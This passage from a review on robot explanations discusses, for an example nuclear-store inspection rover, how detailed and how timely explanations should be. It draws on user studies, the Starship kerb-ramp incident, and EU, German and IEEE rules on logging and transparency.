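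| Level | Instructions | Words | Speaking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Eight, given one at a time, such as "Turn left 90 degrees" and then "Move forward" | 30 | 12 s |
| Medium | Four, given one at a time, such as "Turn left and move forward" | 23 | 9 s |
| Low | One, given at the start: "Turn left, then turn right and then right again and finally turn left" | 13 | 5 s |

Kumar and colleagues timed each student and counted collisions, wrong movements and requests to the experimenter for clarification. The students also rated, from 1 to 5, how fluent the interaction was, how adequate the explanations were and how much they trusted the robot. The researchers predicted that the medium level would work best under the time limit and the high level without it.

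The low level was the worst on all seven measures, with or without a time limit. Students took longer, hit the obstacle more often and made more wrong movements after the shortest message. The difference between the high and medium levels was less clear. The table gives the *p*-values for this comparison, and the high level did better wherever the value was below 0.05.

| Measure | With the 70-second limit | Without a limit |
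|---|---|---|
| Completion time | 0.98 | 0.26 |
| Collisions | 1.0 | 0.025 |
| Wrong movements | 0.11 | 0.003 |
| Requests for clarification | 0.123 | 0.044 |
| Fluency | 0.54 | 0.155 |
| Adequacy of explanation | 0.327 | 0.002 |
| Trust | 0.202 | 0.076 |

The extra detail helped on four measures when there was no time limit, but made no significant difference on any measure when there was one. This doesn't establish that time pressure cancels the benefit of detail, because Kumar and colleagues analysed the two groups separately and report no test of whether the limit changed the effect of detail. With 30 people in each group, a real benefit could easily reach significance in one group but not in the other.

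They also say in their discussion that the result contradicts earlier claims that urgent tasks call for brief explanations, but in their conclusion they say that it agrees with those claims. The data fit a weaker claim, that fairly brief messages can be enough when time is limited. Nothing in the data suggests that the detailed messages did any harm.

This may be because the high level needed only seven more words than the medium level, or about three seconds of speech out of 70, so being brief saved very little time. The low level saved about four more seconds of speech, but the students lost more time than that through confusion.

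The low level also differed from the higher levels in more than brevity. The robot gave all its instructions at once, so the students had to remember four turns while steering. At the higher levels, they could carry out each instruction before hearing the next, an advantage that the time budget doesn't capture. At the low level, the robot also left out the forward moves that students had to make after every turn. Kumar and colleagues attribute the low level's poor results largely to giving the instructions all at once, but they did not test a detailed message given that way, because they expected it to overload people. Their study therefore can't separate the effect of when the robot spoke from the effect of what it left out.

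The interviews are also evidence against a single rule. Of the 30 students with a time limit, 13 preferred the high level, 12 the medium and two the low, and three had no clear preference. Some said that detail calmed them because they could follow each instruction without thinking much, while others said that it slowed them down. Without a limit, 16 preferred the high level and nine the medium.

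This is hard to apply to the rover, mainly because the robot's messages were instructions, not reasons. Nobody can tell from "Turn left" why the robot stopped or whether it was right to. Someone following a route needs every step, but someone judging a detour may need only one fact. The students were also in no danger and had far more than four seconds. All of them had programmed robots before, though none had operated one remotely. Kumar and colleagues think people who knew the surroundings might have managed with a shorter message given once, and the rover's operator probably knows the store well.

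### Several brief reasons or one detailed one

*Explainable Autonomy* (Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues, 2018) studied explanations that give reasons. The robots were autonomous underwater vehicles, which people on the surface can't watch directly and which can send back only limited, unreliable data. An operator types a question into a chat window beside the mission map, and the software replies with possible reasons and a confidence level for each.

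The researchers wanted to know whether it was better to shorten each reason or to give fewer of them. They used two terms from Kulesza and others' 2013 study of song recommendations. Completeness is how many of the reasons an explanation includes. Soundness is how fully it reflects the underlying model, which in this study meant how much detail each reason contained. An explanation with low soundness can still be true, because it may only lack detail.

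The difference is easiest to see in the replies to "Why is the vehicle spiralling up?", which are paraphrased here:

| Version | Reply |
|---|---|
| Several detailed reasons | It may be getting a GPS fix at the start of the survey to improve the data, or moving to its safe depth of 5 m. |
| One detailed reason | It is getting a GPS fix at the start of the survey to improve the data. |
| Several brief reasons | It may be getting a GPS fix, or moving to its safe depth. |

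In each version, the software marked its reasons as medium confidence. When the operator asked again later, the software had more data and confirmed the GPS fix with high confidence.

Twenty-one people who worked on software for underwater vehicles watched videos of three such exchanges, with seven people assigned to each version. They gave two ratings from 1 to 7, one for how much the explanations had improved their understanding of how the vehicles work and one for how much they had improved their understanding of what the vehicles were doing. Chiyah Garcia and colleagues call the average of these ratings the general mental-model score.

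| Rating | Several brief reasons | Several detailed reasons | One detailed reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the vehicles work | 5.57 | 5.05 | 4.81 |
| What they were doing | 6.14 | 5.57 | 5.19 |
| General mental-model score | 5.86 | 5.31 | 5.00 |
| Worth reading | 6.24 | 5.76 | 5.62 |
| Trust | 72.0% | 76.7% | 68.4% |

Several brief reasons scored highest on everything except trust, and the researchers report that this lead was significant for the first three ratings. But the test statistic for the general score is about the largest that three groups of seven could produce, which would require almost no overlap between the groups. The spread of the scores rules that out. The test therefore appears to have counted several ratings from the same person as if they came from different people, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The scores are also people's opinions of their own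 understanding, and nobody checked whether the participants could predict what a vehicle would do.

One of the videos shows how leaving out a reason can cause trouble. The most likely reason changed between the operator's first question and the second. People who had seen both possible reasons were prepared for this, but to those who had seen only one, the second answer seemed to contradict the first. Chiyah Garcia and colleagues think this may explain why people trusted the one-reason version less. But by the third video, the one-reason group gave the highest ratings for understanding how the vehicles work. The researchers suggest that giving one reason at a time might suit less urgent situations, where people can build up their understanding gradually. If so, people should get more reasons when time is short, which is the opposite of the common advice. However, the study did not vary time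 pressure, and nobody had to make a decision while the vehicle was moving.

Experts may also need less detail than other people. In the song study, explanations that were both highly sound and highly complete worked best, although Kulesza and others had too few participants for statistical tests. Chiyah Garcia and colleagues suggest that their own participants gained nothing from reading the details because they already knew them. An operator of underwater vehicles knows why a vehicle would surface for a GPS fix, but a bystander might not, and a brief explanation could omit the only part that would tell them.

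Two features of the software limit how far its results apply to the rover. First, it listed several reasons because it could not determine which was correct, whereas the rover's Explainer can usually find the cause in the trace. Second, its reasons came from an expert who watched recorded missions and described aloud what the vehicles were probably doing. The method therefore works with any kind of control software, but its explanations match the expert's account of the vehicle and may not match the process that controlled it, so a high rating is not evidence that an explanation was faithful.

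### Accepting advice in a hurry

Neither study shows whether hurried people notice when a robot is wrong. Some evidence comes from outside robotics, where researchers have tested how time pressure affects people's use of AI advice.

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) had people choose medicines for imaginary aliens using logical rules. Some saw a recommendation with a short explanation before they decided, some saw it after making an initial choice, some saw a mixture, and some had no help. In an experiment with 316 people, those who saw the advice first overrelied on it more often under time pressure and were quicker than the other groups. This pattern did not appear among people without time pressure.

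An earlier experiment with 159 people switched the timer on and off every five minutes. Once people had worked with the timer on, their behaviour stayed much the same after it was switched off. Similarly, an operator who has just dealt with an emergency might keep accepting the rover's explanations too quickly during the next routine detour.

In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) asked 302 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine. Participants made a first judgement, saw an AI's advice and then made a final decision. The advice was wrong for half the reviews. In one condition, participants earned a bonus only for correct answers given within 30 seconds. They rushed more than they had to, taking about 20 seconds on average, compared with about 30 without a limit.

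One group also read explanations written by ChatGPT. Without time pressure, these explanations helped people accept correct advice and reject wrong advice, but the benefit disappeared under time pressure. The explanations were unfaithful by design, because the researchers gave ChatGPT a label to justify, and it could have justified the opposite label for the same review. The study shows that people in a hurry benefit less from persuasive text, but it doesn't show whether faithful explanations would have helped them more.

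Time pressure affects professionals too. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. Half the images came with a timer. Time pressure made the experts rely more on the AI. The researchers had also expected time pressure to strengthen confirmation bias, the tendency to favour advice that agrees with one's own earlier judgement, but it seemed to weaken the bias.

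Time pressure doesn't always have the same effect, though. Swaroop and colleagues cite work by Cao and others in which reliance on AI advice rose or fell depending on the task and when the pressure began.

The rover's operator is also in a different position from the participants in these studies, who had to choose an answer and could accept or reject the software's. The operator is watching an action that is already under way and will continue unless someone intervenes, so relying too much on the rover means letting a wrong detour stand. Doing nothing is the easiest response in a hurry, which might make overreliance worse with the rover, but none of these studies tested that. The studies also used screens and involved no physical danger. They give good reason to doubt that an explanation will protect a hurried operator from the robot's mistakes, but they can't be used to estimate how often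 it would fail.

As a precaution, a robot can keep some form of "my sensors tell me" even in a short answer. "Sensor reads high radiation" has no more words than "There is high radiation". Leaving out the sensor to save time makes a rover's answer sound more certain than it is, and the listener is already less likely to question it.

### Which words to cut

The two robot studies suggest shortening each reason before leaving any out. Kumar and colleagues tested medium instructions that combined the steps but kept them all, and these worked much better than the message that omitted some. The experts in the underwater study preferred several brief reasons to one detailed reason. Both studies have serious limits and they measured different things, so this is more a sensible starting point for a design than an established rule.

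Suppose the rover's agent gave up on Waypoint B because the radiation ahead was above the threshold at which the rover prefers to turn away, and because the battery was too low for the trip. The table shows three ways to explain this, again at 2.5 words per second.

| Answer | Words | Speaking time |
|---|---|---|
| Radiation ahead is 62 microsieverts per hour, above the avoidance threshold of 50, and the battery is at 28%, below the 30% needed to drive to B. | 29 | 12 s |
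| Radiation ahead is 62 microsieverts per hour, above the avoidance threshold of 50. | 13 | 5 s |
| High radiation and low battery. | 5 | 2 s |

The second answer is true and comes from the trace, but an operator who hears it may decide that one reading is worth the radiation and send the rover back to B, where its battery could run out. The third answer is less than half as long and would prevent that mistake. It leaves out the figures, so the operator can't tell whether the radiation is slightly or far above the threshold. If that would change the decision, the number 62 is worth including, since it adds only one word.

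To be faithful, a short answer must not lead an operator who accepts it as complete to a false conclusion about what the rover will do. Checking that each statement matches the trace isn't enough, because the second answer would pass even though it misleadingly implies that radiation was the only obstacle.

Winikoff's contrastive method does leave out whole reasons, but only ones that don't bear on the choice the person asked about. The battery level is a reason for going to C instead of B, so the method would keep it if the agent's conditions record it. If the low battery had ruled out both waypoints equally, it would not explain the choice between them. It could still matter to an operator who was about to send the rover somewhere else, but a robot given only the question couldn't detect that plan.

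Bohlender and Köhl's argument about the minimum size of an explanation implies that sometimes no adequate answer will fit in the time available. A rover with one second of speaking time, for example, can say only two words, and an answer cut below the minimum would no longer explain anything. It may be better for the rover to say "Entering Bay 3" without giving a reason, or to stop at the entrance to the bay until the operator has heard the reason. Stopping changes *T* in the time budget, which rewording the answer cannot do. In most places, stopping is a minor inconvenience for a slow inspection rover, although the designers would have to make an exception where the rover is blocking an exit or standing in high radiation. For a vehicle in fast traffic, stopping could be more dangerous than the lack of an explanation.

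## Whether to explain before, during or after the event

The rover can give the operator more time by stopping at the entrance to Bay 3 or by announcing the detour earlier. If it announces the detour 20 seconds before it enters the bay instead of six, the same ten-word message leaves the operator 14 seconds to spare. But the rover has to know about the detour that far ahead. It may detect a gradual rise in radiation early enough, but it can't detect a trolley around a corner in advance. After the detour, the rover can explain it fully, but it is too late for anyone to prevent it.

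| When the rover speaks | Illustrative message | What the operator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Before | Radiation is rising near B. I may turn off through Bay 3 in 20 seconds. | Stop the rover or clear the bay |
| During | In Bay 3, heading for Waypoint C. Two minutes to go. | Keep people out of its way and plan the next task |
| After | I skipped B at 10:42 because radiation was 62 µSv/h. I took no reading there. | Send it back, change the threshold or report the gap |

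The message given during the detour helps people coordinate with the rover by letting them predict what it will do next. Arnold and colleagues point out that when a robot explains what it is doing, it implicitly commits to what it will do next. If the rover says it is heading for C and then turns again, it has to correct itself, or a technician may walk into its new path.

An explanation after the event supports repair, learning and blame, which all depend on what the robot was trying to do. In an example from Arnold and colleagues, a robot that drops something may have fumbled it, or may have let go because it wrongly believed that a user had told it to. An engineer who only saw the object fall wouldn't know whether to check the gripper or the speech recognition.

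### The robot on the kerb ramp

On 21 October 2019 Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student at the University of Pittsburgh, was crossing Forbes Avenue in her power wheelchair. A Starship Technologies food delivery robot was sitting on the kerb ramp she needed to use to get onto the pavement at the far side. According to her account on the website of the National Center on Disability and Journalism, the robot didn't move as the walk signal was ending, and she was still in the road when the traffic light turned green. She squeezed past. "It's terrifying because there is nothing I can do in the moment," she tweeted (quoted in Martines, 2019, *Pitt suspends delivery robots after wheelchair user reports safety hazard*).

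The university paused testing less than two hours after her posts, according to The Pitt News' *Pitt pauses testing of Starship robots due to safety concerns* (2019). The next day a Starship spokesman apologised and explained that the robots were meant to wait behind the ramp, but a mapping error had put this one in the wrong place. The spokesman said the company had updated its map of that intersection and was reviewing the others. This explanation was useful for repair, but it came too late to help Ackerman get out of the road.

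A message might have helped if it had reached her before she started to cross, because she could have waited or crossed elsewhere. Once she was in the road, she needed the robot to move, and listening to its reasons would only have delayed her. The robot probably couldn't have warned her anyway, because a robot can only warn people about problems it can detect. If the map was wrong, the robot was waiting where its software had directed it, and the software had detected no problem.

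The later explanation also changed. *Starship issues new statement about food robots after reviewing footage* (Wolfe, 2019) reports that Starship sent a second statement that night, without the apology, after watching video from the robot's camera. The spokesman said the video showed Ackerman travelling "past the robot without stopping". Pittsburgh City Paper reports that she stood by the word "trapped", which she said referred to having to change her path. The video could show her path but not why the robot had stopped on the ramp. By 24 October, the company was calling its map update "an added precaution" in a statement quoted by Martines.

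Another wheelchair user, Alisa Grishman, told Martines that a robot on a kerb ramp had once held her up for three traffic-light cycles, so the problem may have been wider than a single mapping mistake. When testing resumed, CBS News' *Food Delivery Robot Resumes Testing On Pitt Campus* reported that Starship had changed the routes to leave extra space at crossings and that people would supervise the robots.

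### When people want to know

A robot that explained everything it did would soon become a nuisance, so researchers have studied which situations call for an explanation. In *When Do People Want an Explanation from a Robot?* (2024), Wachowiak and others showed 186 participants 16 videos covering seven types of situation, from successful interactions to errors and things the robot could not do, and asked whether and how they wanted the robot to communicate.

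The researchers ranked the situations by how necessary people thought an explanation was, and some of the differences were statistically significant. Explaining why was among the two highest-rated responses in every situation except when the robot behaved normally and succeeded. Other responses, such as apologising or asking for help, suited far fewer situations. The researchers found no significant link between people's preferences and individual factors such as their general attitude to robots, so a designer can probably start with one rule for everyone about which events to explain. But all the questions concerned what the robot should say after the interaction, so the study can't show whether people would have preferred to hear it earlier.

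A robot's movements might make a spoken explanation unnecessary. In *Reasons People Want Explanations After Unrecoverable Pre-Handover Failures*, Han and Yanco (2020) analysed an experiment in which 372 people watched a robot fail to hand over a cup. The cup was slightly out of the robot's reach, but participants didn't know that. The robot did nothing, looked at the cup, or looked at it while repeatedly moving an arm towards it. In each case it either shook its head or didn't, which made six conditions.

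Participants wanted an explanation in all six. Some took the headshake for disobedience, and the arm movements left people unsure what the robot intended. Their reasons for wanting an explanation included the following:

| Reason | Participants |
|---|---|
| The failure did not meet their expectations | 98 (26.3%) |
| To confirm that the robot would do the task, do it correctly or be capable of it | 82 (22%) |
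| To understand the robot better | about 53 (14.3%) |
| To fix the robot or get help for it | 43 (11.6%) |
| To correct their own request or behaviour | 21 (5.6%) |

Someone who learns that the cup is out of reach can push it closer and ask again. An explanation after one attempt can therefore also be a warning before the next, so it is worth giving promptly. However, the robot failed in every condition, so this experiment alone can't show that failure makes people want an explanation. The 2024 study is more informative on that point because it included successes.

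Failure may matter partly because it is surprising. Wang and colleagues asked the 33 people in their kitchen-robot survey to rate their surprise at each of the robot's actions from 1 to 5 and to say whether they wanted an explanation. Each extra point of surprise multiplied the odds of wanting one by 3.30 (95% confidence interval 1.93 to 5.62).

Wang and colleagues describe this as being "more than three times as likely" to want an explanation, but the figure compares odds, not probabilities. If the model used the ratings as participants gave them, the probability rises from about 42% at a rating of 1 to 71% at 2, an increase of about 1.7 times, and to 89% at 3. The analysis also appears to treat 120 responses from 33 people as independent, which would make the confidence interval too narrow. The direction of the effect is plausible, but its size is uncertain.

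Their software explains actions that are likely to surprise the user. For each action, it keeps a set of actions the user would expect next. If the robot is about to do something outside that set, the software triggers an explanation and adds the action to the set. It can keep separate sets for different users, because the person who gave an order knows why the robot is driving to the kitchen, but someone else in the room may not.

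An advantage of this method is that it can trigger an explanation before the rover turns. But it can also stop explaining an action too soon. Suppose the rover turns away from B on Monday because of a trolley and explains why. On Tuesday it turns away because of high radiation, but the software gives no explanation because the operator has seen that turn before. A safer version would store the reason with each action and explain again when the reason changes. It would also always announce safety-related events, however familiar.

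### Explaining a failure before it happens

*Reactive or Proactive?* (LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) compared explanations given before and after a robot's action failed. A wheeled robot with an arm had to put a screw in a container called a caddy, as part of a gearbox kit. An experimenter caused one of three problems: the screw bin was empty, the bin moved while the robot was using it, or the caddy was out of reach.

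The baseline system said only that it could not complete its task. The reactive system waited for an action to fail and then explained the failure, for example by saying that it could not pick up the screw because it could not detect one. The proactive system continually checked the assumptions behind each action, such as whether its camera image was up to date. When an assumption no longer held, it named the problem and said what it would not be able to do. It therefore spoke after the problem arose but before attempting the action that would probably fail.

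The researchers analysed responses from 186 people, the same number as in the 2024 study above. Each person watched three videos, each showing a different system with a different problem. The ratings below are means on a seven-point scale.

| Measure | Baseline | Reactive | Proactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 3.66 | 4.08 | 4.47 |
| The explanation helped me understand the failure | 2.41 | 4.85 | 5.91 |
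| The robot explained at an appropriate time | 3.76 | 4.35 | 5.52 |
| The robot should have explained sooner | 4.71 | 4.91 | 3.74 |
| Identified the cause: empty bin | 24% | 38% | 63% |
| Identified the cause: moved bin | 59% | 57% | 73% |
| Identified the cause: caddy out of reach | 33% | 39% | 81% |
| Preferred this explanation | 7 people | 49 people | 127 people |

The proactive system did significantly better than the reactive one on all of these measures. The questions about the cause, unlike the ratings, tested what people had understood. When the caddy was out of reach, twice as many people identified the cause with the proactive explanation as with the reactive one.

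The proactive messages also contained better information, which weakens this apparently strong support for explaining early. They gave the reason the robot would fail, while the reactive messages gave only the action that had failed. Timing may therefore have had no effect on the results for identifying the cause.

Even the timing ratings partly reflect what the systems said. The baseline and reactive systems spoke at the same point, yet people rated the reactive system's timing as significantly more appropriate. The question about explaining sooner is better evidence about timing. Answers for those two systems did not differ significantly, while the proactive system scored about a point better than either, so people apparently noticed and preferred the earlier message. To measure how much timing contributes to understanding, researchers would have to have the robot give the same cause at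 both the earlier and later moments.

Participants also only watched and didn't have to move the bin back, so the study doesn't show how much time an earlier explanation would save. All the failures were real, whereas a proactive system will sometimes predict a failure that would not have happened, and an operator who hears several false alarms may stop listening. One participant was willing to wait while the robot tried to solve the problem itself before reporting it. For the rover, a reasonable rule would be to try again silently if a delay is harmless, but to speak at once if the problem could endanger someone.

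LeMasurier and colleagues suggest that the method could also help people who operate robots remotely, by predicting that a command will fail and explaining why. If the operator sends the rover to B with too little charge, the rover could do a dry run and report the battery level before setting off, while the operator can still choose a nearer waypoint.

### Before or after a manoeuvre

An experiment by Haspiel and others, described by Cruz and colleagues, varied timing more directly in automated cars. The four conditions were no explanation, an explanation seven seconds before the car acted, one second before, and seven seconds after. Earlier explanations led to better understanding.

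Seven seconds is long enough to hear a sentence and look at the road, but one second is too short to respond. A car can explain a manoeuvre seven seconds ahead only if it has already planned the manoeuvre, which is realistic for a lane change before a junction but not for swerving around a child who has just run into the road. Early explanations are therefore easiest to give for routine manoeuvres, where people need them least.

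Explaining afterwards is still useful when a car asks its driver to take back control (a takeover request). A driver who has just taken the wheel needs to look at the road, and can find out why the car asked a minute later. *Explain It for Safety*, a paper on explanations in traffic by Schwammberger, Rakow and colleagues, cites a 2018 study of takeover requests by Körber and others as evidence that timely explanations improve understanding. The 2018 study's title describes the explanations as "post hoc", so the study seems to support explaining afterwards more than explaining early.

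### Explanations that lower the risk

Schwammberger and colleagues make a more ambitious argument for explaining early, which is that in a traffic conflict, an explanation can reduce the danger itself if it reaches the right recipient in time. In their main example, an automated car A detects an obstacle in its lane. It can brake and hit the obstacle, steer into the roadside posts, or enter the opposite lane, where car B is approaching. The last option becomes safer if B moves over, and B is more likely to do so if it has information about the obstacle.

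They define a conflict using game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others do. A and B are in conflict if three conditions hold:

1. A could achieve its goals if it also controlled B.
2. B could achieve its goals if it also controlled A.
3. No course of action achieves the goals of both.

If the third condition really holds, an explanation can't let both cars achieve all their goals. It can still show B that lives are at stake, so that B gives up a less important goal, such as keeping its speed. Some conflicts arise from a mistake. B might not move over because it wrongly believes that the edge of its lane is slippery, and correct information could remove the conflict.

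The argument includes a procedure for engineers designing the car. They list the ways a dangerous situation could end safely, describe who the other party might be, and identify which of those parties would leave the risk too high. They then suppose that A could give a perfect explanation, one that is instantaneous and that B can absorb without difficulty. If even that would not reduce the risk enough, they look for a different safety measure. If it would, they still have to show that a real explanation can reduce the risk enough.

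The answer depends heavily on B. A car certified to put saving lives first would probably give way, though perhaps not in time. An uncertified car might be speeding and ignore the message. A human driver presumably wants to avoid a crash but might not understand it. Schwammberger and colleagues accept that real guarantees are hard to give when the recipient is human. A manufacturer should therefore treat such an explanation as an extra precaution, not a substitute for good brakes.

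The message also has to be simple, relevant and suited to the person who receives it. In another example, a cyclist is about to join the road in front of a car that can't stop in time. Schwammberger and colleagues prefer "Don't merge!" to a sentence that gives the reason, because it demands less of the cyclist's attention. This is sensible, but it weakens their case for explanations in particular, because "Don't merge!" is an instruction without a reason. The safety benefit may often come from a warning, and the reason can follow once the danger has passed.

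Even a short warning can do harm if it makes the cyclist look at the car instead of the road. A simple model shows the trade-off. Let *p*<sub>0</sub> be the probability of a collision without the message, *p*<sub>1</sub> the probability if the cyclist understands it in time, *q* the probability that they do, and *d* the probability of collision that distraction adds. The message reduces the risk only if

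*q* × (*p*<sub>0</sub> − *p*<sub>1</sub>) > *d*

Suppose the message would cut the probability of a collision from 10% to 2% if the cyclist understood it in time, and there is a 50% chance of that. The expected benefit is four percentage points, so the message is worth giving if the distraction it causes adds less than that to the probability of a collision. If street noise reduces the chance of understanding to 10%, the benefit falls to 0.8 points, and a small distraction could outweigh it.

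These figures are invented, and measuring the real ones would be difficult. Schwammberger and colleagues have not yet tested their proposal with users and suggest starting in a simulator. They also mention work by Bairy and Fränzle on choosing when to explain based on how much attention a person can spare. Timing explanations this way could reduce *d*, but in an emergency the car can't wait for a better moment.

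### A short message now and a full account later

A robot can give different parts of an explanation at different times. For the car that swerves around an obstacle, Schwammberger and colleagues suggest telling passengers "Evading the obstacle in front" at the time and giving regulators a more detailed report afterwards. The rover could similarly say "Entering Bay 3. High radiation near B" and give the figures when the operator has time to ask.

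To produce the first message quickly, Schwammberger and colleagues propose building an explanation model before the vehicle goes into use, in the form of a tree that links each action to the conditions that could justify it. One branch for entering the opposite lane might contain the conditions that the lane is fairly clear, the car can't brake in time and the roadside is blocked. During the drive, the software monitors the situation, determines whether anyone needs an explanation, finds the branch that applies and puts it into words for the recipient.

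The tree saves time because engineers have already worked out the possible reasons. But it describes the software as it was when they built the tree. If an update changes how the car chooses a lane and nobody updates the tree, the car could give a quick, fluent explanation that doesn't match how it made the choice. The rover avoids this problem if it takes its short message from the reasoning trace.

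The full account depends on what the robot stored at the time. For the rover, the minimum would be roughly as follows.

| What to store | Why someone may need it later |
|---|---|
| Beliefs, active goal, chosen plan and rejected plans | To find out why the rover acted |
| Sensor data from before, during and after the event | To check whether the beliefs were true |
| Versions of the map, rules and software then in use | To reproduce the decision after an update |
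| Every message, with its time and recipient | To establish what people knew when they acted |
| Commands and overrides from people | To separate the rover's decisions from theirs |

The Pittsburgh incident shows why video isn't enough. To check whether a mapping error put the robot on the ramp, an investigator would need the map as it was that afternoon. Starship corrected the map within about a day, which was right for other wheelchair users, but a company that overwrites the old version destroys the evidence. Recording also has to start before anyone knows something will go wrong. The rover could always keep the last few minutes of sensor data and save them permanently whenever it changes its route, stops unexpectedly or receives a complaint.

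The short account and the later, full one must give the same cause, just as answers to different people must. If the full account gives a different cause, the robot or its operator should say what was wrong with the first account. Otherwise, people will reasonably suspect that someone has chosen the more convenient version.

Finally, people can request the full account only if they know whom to ask. *An Uber delivery bot bumped into her* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, May 2026) reports that a delivery robot hit Li Gordon-Washington, 25, from behind at a street corner in Philadelphia. When she called around to report it, nobody seemed to know which government agency, if any, was responsible for logging complaints. If a company deletes routine footage after a week, someone who takes two weeks to find the right office will be too late to get it.

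## What laws and standards require, and for whom

The laws that apply to robots mostly let authorities demand records. They give operators a limited right to an explanation and give bystanders almost no right to one. When a delivery robot hit Li Gordon-Washington, she could not find the office that should have logged her complaint. Even if she had found it, she might have had no right to learn why the robot hit her.

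### What European law will require machines to tell operators

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, sets the clearest duty. From 20 January 2027, it requires a machine, where relevant, to tell its operators what it plans to do and why, in terms they can understand. The rover would do this by saying "Entering Bay 3. High radiation near B."

The duty to explain covers only planned actions, so it doesn't require a robot to tell an operator why it took a detour yesterday. It appears in a list of ergonomic principles meant to reduce operators' fatigue and stress, and it protects only operators. A technician who happens to be nearby is entitled to a warning but not an explanation. If the person starting a machine can't make sure that the danger zone is empty, the machine must first give a sound or light signal, early enough for people to leave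 or stop the machine.

The duty also applies only to machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that operate with varying levels of autonomy. It may well not cover the rover, whose hand-written plans don't evolve. It does cover a robot that keeps learning, which makes some sense because a machine that changes is more likely to surprise the people around it. But faithful reasons for such a robot's behaviour are much harder to produce, so the duty covers the machines for which engineers are least able to meet it.

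The rover might also be exempt because the Regulation excludes machinery specially designed for or used in a nuclear installation if conforming might undermine the installation's nuclear safety. Telling an operator why the rover turned is unlikely to do that, so the rover's owner would need another reason to use the exclusion. The Regulation also excludes road vehicles and machines built specially for the police.

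The same self-evolving machines must record data about the safety-related decisions their software makes and keep the data for a year. The data are "exclusively" for showing that the machine conforms to the rules, after a national authority makes a reasoned request. An injured technician can't use this provision to see them. For all machines, a log of interventions and new safety software must remain available for five years on the same terms.

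Machines must also collect evidence of changes to their software or configuration. If the rover's map counts as configuration, this evidence would help an inspector find out who moved Waypoint X. Operators must not be able to change settings or rules if the change could create a hazard. The shopping robot that dropped a rule when its user said "make it so" would violate this requirement if the rule protected anyone's safety.

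The Regulation also requires that information for controlling a machine not overload the operator, which limits how much information the machine may give. But the Regulation gives the operator no procedure for demanding an answer. National authorities enforce it by ordering corrections or taking the machine off the market.

### Two articles of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 contains two provisions that look like rights to an explanation. Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to design it so that deployers can interpret its output and use it properly. A deployer is whoever uses the system professionally, which for the rover would be the company that runs the waste store. Article 13 gives members of the public no right to an explanation.

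Article 86 lets people affected by a decision ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies only if the decision has legal effects or affects the person about as seriously, and if it rests on a system for one of the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment or credit scoring. The right does not cover listed systems that serve as safety components in critical infrastructure.

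Few robots make decisions of that kind. If an employer used a warehouse robot's data to evaluate workers, a worker with a bad evaluation could use Article 86 to ask how the data had counted against her, but not to ask why the robot drove into her path.

A robot is more likely to count as high-risk by another route, which covers AI used as a safety component in a product that needs an independent check under EU product law. Article 86 doesn't apply to robots that qualify this way. Article 13 can, but only if machinery law is in the part of the Act's product list to which the Act applies in full, and a manufacturer needs to check that in the amended text. Cars are in a different part of the list, so neither article applies to them directly.

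No robot maker has to comply with Article 13 yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), amendments known as the Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products.

### A record that an injured person can obtain

Germany's Road Traffic Act shows what a right for the injured person might look like. Under section 63a, a car with a highly or fully automated driving function must store the time and its position whenever control passes between the driver and the system, the system prompts the driver to take over, or the system develops a fault. After an accident involving the car, its keeper must arrange for the data to be passed to anyone who needs it to bring or defend a legal claim. The keeper normally deletes the data after six months, or after three years if there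 was an accident.

This gives the person who was hit direct access to part of the record, which neither EU text offers. The data shows who was driving, which is often what the parties dispute, but not why the car failed to brake. A separate section covers cars that need no driver. It requires much more data, including speed, weather, software status and external commands, and lets the federal motor transport authority ask for it.

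### Levels of transparency

Standards go into more detail than these laws about what a robot should be able to answer, but they are voluntary unless a contract, a regulator or a court requires them. The most specific one for robots is IEEE 7001-2021, the *Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems*, which the IEEE (2022), an engineers' association, published in March 2022.

Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021) described the draft standard in *IEEE P7001* while they were working on it. The draft has five groups of beneficiaries: users, the public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers with expert witnesses. Developers are not among them, because they have to apply the standard. Each group has its own scale from 0 (no transparency) to 5. The table shortens two of the scales. The draft left level 5 for users undefined, so the table's entry for that level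 follows the summary by Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez (2025) in *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI*.

| Level | For users | For accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A recording of the robot's surroundings before and during an accident |
| 2 | An interactive version of that information | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and actuator outputs |
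| 3 | Answers to "why did you just do that?" | A log in a standard format that includes high-level decisions |
| 4 | Answers to "what would you do if … ?" | A log that includes the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs and context | Tools for visualising the log |

Level 3 for users requires an explanation of a past action, and level 4 requires something like the rover's dry run. Level 4 for investigators requires something close to a reasoning trace. A rover built as Luckcuck and colleagues propose could therefore reach level 4 for both users and investigators. That was more than robots usually achieved in 2021.

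Winfield and colleagues describe quite a different scale for bystanders. At the lowest level, the robot identifies itself as a machine, and higher levels add warnings and information about the data it collects. Cogo Guebara could have met a patrol robot that did all of this and still not have known where the alert button led.

A system complies with the draft if it reaches level 1 for just one group, so a robot with a decent manual and no log could qualify. Winfield and colleagues accept that a bare claim of compliance would be misleading, and say that a manufacturer should report the level for each group. In their example, an imaginary company designing a vacuum-cleaning robot for hospitals chooses levels 1 and 2 for users and level 3 for investigators. It has to justify leaving out the higher levels, and its reason is that the robot has few behaviours and can signal them with lights and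 sounds. A nurse who finds the robot blocking a doorway might disagree, but she could see who made the decision and why.

The test for each level is whether the feature is present. The draft's definition of transparency also requires information to be honest, meaning neither false nor deceptive, but a "why" button that gave a plausible but made-up explanation could pass a check for the button alone. Winikoff and colleagues' own scoresheet has a separate question on how reliable the explanations are.

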